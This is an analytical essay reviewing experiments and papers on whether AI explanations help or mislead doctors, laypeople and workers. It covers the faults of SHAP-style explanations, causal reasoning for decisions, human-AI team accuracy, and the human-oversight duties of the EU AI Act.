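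Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. In one experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the AI judged ten of them correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

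Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. When the AI was right, they raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. Laypeople still gained overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice in any format barely affected their accuracy. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 points and written explanations raised it by 17.7, though the difference was not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues found the opposite order among radiologists.

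*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with chest X-rays, also found that written explanations can do harm. It tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read X-rays but were not radiologists. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI, and adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI's finding was wrong, accurate explanations made things worse, because true details can support a false conclusion.

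### Expertise, task and timing

Much of this pattern is consistent with differences in expertise. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, and most resisted wrong diagnoses unless these came first in a list. Laypeople and students had less knowledge with which to check the reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) also reports a gain among specialists. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone, although 20 of them did worse with explanations.

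The primary care physicians' resistance to wrong advice is weaker evidence for expertise than it seems. Without AI, they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. But people who could not have diagnosed the other images anyway also count as deferential, so the measure does not separate a lack of skill from a willingness to follow the AI.

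The tasks are also scored differently. A radiologist types a single diagnosis, which is either right or wrong, but a student who moves ten points from the right drug to the wrong one loses accuracy even if the right drug remains the first choice. The students' loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show how many more wrong decisions they made.

The timing of the advice does not explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues had some people answer before seeing the advice and showed it to others immediately. In most groups, the proportion of deferential people was higher when they saw the advice first. Among physicians, this increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. But explanations still misled the students in Wuhan, who answered first, and the radiologists, who gave only one diagnosis per patient, mostly rejected wrong chain-of-thought advice.

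A study of film recommendations also suggests that what readers already know matters. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, showed 759 people in the United States films that GPT-4 Turbo had recommended. On a seven-point scale, willingness to watch averaged 4.61 without an explanation, 4.36 with a generic one and 4.85 with one that linked the film to others the person had seen. Since a film choice has no correct answer, the study cannot show whether explanations improve decisions. It does show that fluent text does not always persuade people, who in this case knew their own taste in films. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), reports that the laypeople judging moles instead found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

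## How explanations mislead, and what human oversight requires

Feuerriegel is one of 17 researchers who warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) that explanations can do harm. They argue from earlier research and invented examples, many about a bank that turns down a loan application, and report no new experiment.

They start from the idea that whether an explanation is good depends on who will use it and what for. An engineer may want to repair the model, a loan officer to catch a wrong score, and a rejected applicant to find out what to change. The setting matters too, since people can expect a fuller account of a refused loan than of an advert they were shown. A method such as SHAP does the same calculation in every case, so it cannot suit all of them.

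Martens and colleagues call an explanation good if it fits the recipient's mental model, or their picture of how something works. Fit alone is a risky standard. As they point out, a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's existing beliefs, even though the AI works differently. An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning it matches what produced the model's output.

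### Seven faults in a loan explanation

Unfaithfulness is the first of seven faults that Martens and colleagues illustrate with loans.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The bank cites unstable employment, which the model does not use. |
| Irrelevant | The bank lists every input, although most had no effect on the decision. |
| Unstable | Two runs of SHAP on the same application pick out different inputs. |
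| Incoherent | An applicant with no technical training receives SHAP values. |
| Revealing | "With an income above $3,000 you would have been approved" gives away the bank's threshold. |
| Unnecessary | The bank lists the top 100 inputs when $200 more income would have been enough. |
| Cherry-picked | The bank mentions income, job tenure and loan size, but hides that a man would have got the loan. |

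SHAP averages over every order of the inputs, but twenty inputs have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so software often uses only a random sample of them. The instability arises because two samples can produce different rankings of the inputs.

An explanation can be cherry-picked even when every statement in it is faithful to the model. Suppose a lending model gives one point per $100 of monthly income, one point per year in the current job and two points for being a man, and approves anyone with at least 35 points. A woman who earns $3,000 a month and has been in her job for three years has 33. She would get the loan if she earned $200 more, had two more years in the job, or were a man. The bank can hide the discrimination by telling her only about the income.

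Faithfulness is especially hard to check in a chain-of-thought explanation. A reason can be medically sound even if it didn't produce the diagnosis. In the 2026 radiology experiment, the team assessed whether GPT-4's explanations were correct, which doesn't establish whether they were faithful.

### The harms

Martens and colleagues derive seven harms from these faults. The first is wrong decisions. In their example, a model predicts that a defendant has a low risk of reoffending, but a judge rejects the plea agreement after reading that the defendant's criminal record and unstable employment mattered most to the prediction. The second is the loss of good advice. A credit officer who cannot interpret 20 SHAP values stops using a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

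Explanations can also reveal private information or help people evade detection. A hospital technician who repeatedly requests explanations for the same patient could work out that the patient is a colleague with a genetic risk. Fraudsters who learn that a card company flags round amounts can avoid them. Companies can also use explanations to manipulate people or hide unfair decisions, as the bank does with gender. If the road and a car's late braking both contributed to a crash, the carmaker could blame the road and leave out the braking.

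The last harm is waste. If each explanation costs one cent, a card company that explains all of its 100 million daily transactions spends $1 million a day, mostly on explanations that customers never requested.

The first harm has the strongest experimental evidence. Written explanations made medical students and laypeople more likely to accept wrong advice. For most of the other harms, Martens and colleagues show how they could happen but not how often they do.

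### Facts about the model and facts about the world

People who ask for an explanation may want information that the model cannot provide. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model might have learned that people who apply at three in the morning repay less often. The hour of the application then faithfully answers the first question, but not the second, because applying at noon would not make anyone more likely to repay.

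The semiconductor company dealt with this problem by testing the recommended machines on new wafers. A rejected applicant has no such test.

### Do the warnings contradict the experiments?

The factory experiment happened to meet most of the conditions that Martens and colleagues state. The heatmap had one purpose, to help workers judge a score. The workers knew the boards and could check a marked component by looking at it. The heatmap was probably close to faithful, since it and the score both measured how far a board deviated from a faultless one.

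Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be unreliable and that attackers can manipulate them, but they call their findings generalisable because explanations helped in both settings. If an explanation's value depends on purpose, recipient and context, two inspection tasks with heatmaps cannot show that the findings generalise. The two papers conflict on this point, and the small average benefit in Haag's pooled studies supports the more cautious one.

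An experiment that measures accuracy can also miss an unfaithful explanation that happens to help. Suppose a model recognises lesions partly by a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, but the heatmap marks only the lesion. The heatmap would help radiologists at that hospital, but it wouldn't show them that the model might fail at other hospitals.

Errors in the chain-of-thought explanations in the 2026 experiment did not make the radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis. LMU Klinikum (2026), the university's hospital, describes these explanations as verifiable, but busy doctors may not verify them.

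### Feuerriegel's case for keeping people in charge

In LMU Munich's 2022 interview *AI in management*, Feuerriegel said that AI "can make predictions but not decisions". An AI system can calculate how similar two companies are, he explained, but a manager has to decide whether one should buy the other. His reasons were that AI usually lacks the data for complex decisions, and that people who select the data are already making decisions, even if they don't notice.

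The second premise is that people should make the decisions. In *AI as Co-Driver* (2025), a profile from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), Feuerriegel said that decisions on mergers, takeovers and closures must stay in managers' hands. The profile's stated reason is that they raise fundamental legal and ethical questions. The profile, not Feuerriegel, adds that organisations cannot delegate responsibility to machines.

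Feuerriegel concludes that AI suggestions "must remain plausible and understandable". This rests on the doubtful assumption that people can answer for a decision only if they understand the suggestion behind it. A doctor takes responsibility for relying on a blood test without knowing the chemistry, because the test's error rates are known. An AI's good record on similar cases may sometimes help a decision-maker more than an explanation.

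"Plausible" is also a weaker safeguard than "understandable". Wrong diagnoses can be plausible, as the experiments with written explanations showed. And an AI is most useful to an expert when it is right about something the expert would have thought unlikely.

### From a prediction to a decision

The gap between predicting and deciding is the subject of a comment that Feuerriegel co-wrote. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, start from the fact that a decision changes the outcome. For a treatment, let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with it and Y(0) the outcome without it. The decision depends on the difference:

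effect of the treatment = Y(1) − Y(0)

Suppose treatment lowers patient A's risk of dying from 40% to 38% and patient B's from 20% to 5%. If there is only one dose, B should get it, but a model that predicts only the untreated risk puts A first. In the MCML short film *Beyond Prediction* (2025), Feuerriegel says decision-makers need two crystal balls, "one for each possible action".

Predicting how a treatment will change a patient's outcome is hard because nobody observes the same patient's outcome both with and without it. Hospital records alone don't solve this problem. If doctors treated the patients who looked sickest and many of them recovered, a model trained on the records can mistake such patients for low-risk ones. To estimate the treatment's effect, researchers have to assume that no hidden factor influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient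 had some chance of each option. Randomised experiments usually satisfy the first assumption by design, but researchers using ordinary records can only argue that it holds.

Kern and colleagues therefore regard unverifiable causal assumptions as a "red flag" in high-stakes uses. They accept that a prediction may be enough when the decision doesn't affect the predicted outcome. Their example is discharging a patient from hospital, which typically doesn't change the course of the disease.

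Inspection tasks belong in this easier group. A circuit board is defective whether or not the worker rejects it, and an X-ray shows a lesion whatever the radiologist reports. The 2024 experiments therefore tested how well people judge predictions, but not whether heatmaps help them choose between actions with different effects. A heatmap contains no information about those effects.

The comment also weakens the claim that AI cannot decide. A system that estimates the outcome of every available action can choose one once it is given a goal, and Kern and colleagues discuss systems that carry out decisions automatically. People still have to set the goal and answer for the result, but this has more to do with who holds authority than with what AI is able to do.

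### What AI could not do in 2022

In the 2022 interview, Feuerriegel used a "one-second rule", by which AI can take over anything a person could do in one second, while work that requires creativity or "cognitive thinking" would need people. This no longer describes what AI can do. In the 2026 experiment, GPT-4 diagnosed difficult cases more accurately than the radiologists did, and such diagnoses take people longer than a second.

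Creativity no longer separates people from AI as clearly either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Working separately, people and AI performed about equally well on tasks that required creating something, but AI did better on tasks that required choosing among fixed options.

His point about missing data has held up better. If a company's most important knowledge is in its employees' heads, a more capable model still won't have it. The 2025 profile makes the stronger claim that AI cannot administer justice or do politics. Better AI performance would not settle that claim, because a court's authority doesn't depend only on how often its judgments are right.

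### When the AI alone is more accurate

If people should decide even where the AI is more accurate, that means accepting less accurate decisions. The size of this loss is clearest in experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled such experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* In its successor, *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents search for new studies, extract the numbers and update the results. The effects in the table are standardised differences, as in Haag's analysis.

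| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 from 106 experiments | 1,955 from 420 papers |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but on average the human-AI team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The −0.35 estimate is based on only 171 results, because most of the newer experiments didn't measure how the AI performed alone.

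In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. One set of experiments used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. To get from the AI's 73% to 90%, they must have correctly answered at least 63% of the cases the AI got wrong (0.17 ÷ 0.27). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

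The newer finding on explanations is weaker than it looks because it compares human-AI teams with people who had no AI, so it doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues also treat it as exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

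Radiology is the hard case for Feuerriegel's position because, in both the 2024 and 2026 experiments, the AI alone judged a larger share of cases correctly than the radiologists it advised. A hospital that cared only about that share would have let the AI decide those cases.

One reply is that conditions change. Senoner and colleagues note that dust or different lighting can cause errors in any inspection system, however well it performs otherwise. Suppose that an AI is right 99% of the time on normal days and the team 97%, but that on days with a faulty camera the AI falls to 50% and the team only to 90%. The team is then two points less accurate than the AI on a normal day and 40 points more accurate on a bad one, so it is more accurate overall if more than about one day in 21 is bad. If errors on bad days do ten times as much harm, the team does less harm overall even if only one day in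 200 is bad.

This defence depends on people noticing the failure, which they may not do after months of approving correct answers. But it doesn't require them to review every case. They could handle the cases that the AI flags as unusual and leave the rest to it. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams that divided the work in some way did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the human and the AI, though this result is also exploratory.

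### Accuracy and accountability

A different reply is that oversight is also needed because somebody has to give a patient or a loan applicant reasons, hear objections and correct mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues recognise in their 2024 analysis that comparing a human-AI team with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In such cases, having someone who can answer for the decision may mean accepting a less accurate team.

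Accuracy and accountability call for different explanations. For accuracy, an explanation only has to help people judge better. Marking the right component would be enough, even if the model had used other information. For accountability, the explanation has to be faithful to how the model reached its decision, because a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. Learning that the model gave men two extra points may not make a loan officer's predictions more accurate, but it lets the applicant challenge the decision.

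Accuracy and accountability also require different evidence. To improve accuracy, a hospital should compare doctors working with the AI against the AI alone, and remove the human check where it does harm. Accountability depends on whether doctors have the time and authority to overrule the system and whether patients can get a decision changed, so the hospital should check both. A doctor who signs whatever the AI produces adds neither accuracy nor accountability. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability" in which the real reasons for decisions go unexamined.

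Feuerriegel's argument for human oversight is stronger on accountability than on accuracy. The accuracy argument holds in the factory, where workers with heatmaps outperformed the AI, but not where the AI is better than its supervisors.

### What the EU will require of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments. Companies that supply these systems must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The 2024 experiments and the 2026 radiology experiment measured only some of them.

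| What overseers must be able to do | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions | Nothing |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How often people followed wrong advice, but not their awareness |
| Interpret the output correctly | Only the final answers |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | How often people overrode right and wrong advice |
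| Interrupt the system safely | Nothing |

Article 14 does not require overseers to catch any particular share of errors, or the team to be more accurate than the AI. It mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account, so it doesn't prescribe heatmaps or written reasons. On automation bias, it requires only that people can "remain aware" of the tendency. Awareness may not help much, since the radiologists in the 2024 experiment knew that the AI could make mistakes and still often followed its wrong advice.

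These duties do not apply yet. Under the amending regulation, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Most radiology software will probably fall under the later date. A system that only checks circuit boards for quality may not count as high-risk. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

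Researchers could test the abilities that the experiments left out. In a factory, they could dim the camera's light halfway through a shift to make the AI's scores unreliable, then record how long workers with and without heatmaps take to notice and stop the system.
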